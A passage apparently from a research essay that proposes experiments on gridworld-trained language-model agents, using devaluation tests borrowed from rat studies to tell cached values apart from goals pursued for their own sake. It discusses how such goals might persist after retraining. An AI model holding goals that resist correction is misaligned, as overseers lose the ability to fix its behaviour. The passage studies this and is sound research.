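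For the grid, the experimenter could replace the key with an invented object, so that associations from text would be less likely to explain the result. One copy of the model would train on grids where the object opens doors, and another on grids where it does nothing. The experimenter would then test both on grids without doors, with a prompt that didn't say what the object was for. Any extra detours by the first copy would have to come from its training.

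To separate the explanations further, the experimenter could tell that copy that the object no longer opens anything. If it stopped collecting the object, it was planning afresh or could still correct a cached value. If it kept collecting, the experimenter could resume training with the detours earning nothing. A cached value should fade, as the robot's 3.5 did, while a goal the agent pursued for its own sake would be harder to remove. But slow fading could mean only that the model learns slowly.

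As with the rats, the first test after devaluation has to come before any such feedback. The experimenter should also vary the amount of training, which mattered for rats, and the complexity of the task, because *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that animals tend to stay sensitive to devaluation in complex tasks. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* warns that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, which also makes such a task a weak test. For example, a language model might stop fetching the object because its training data described similar experiments.
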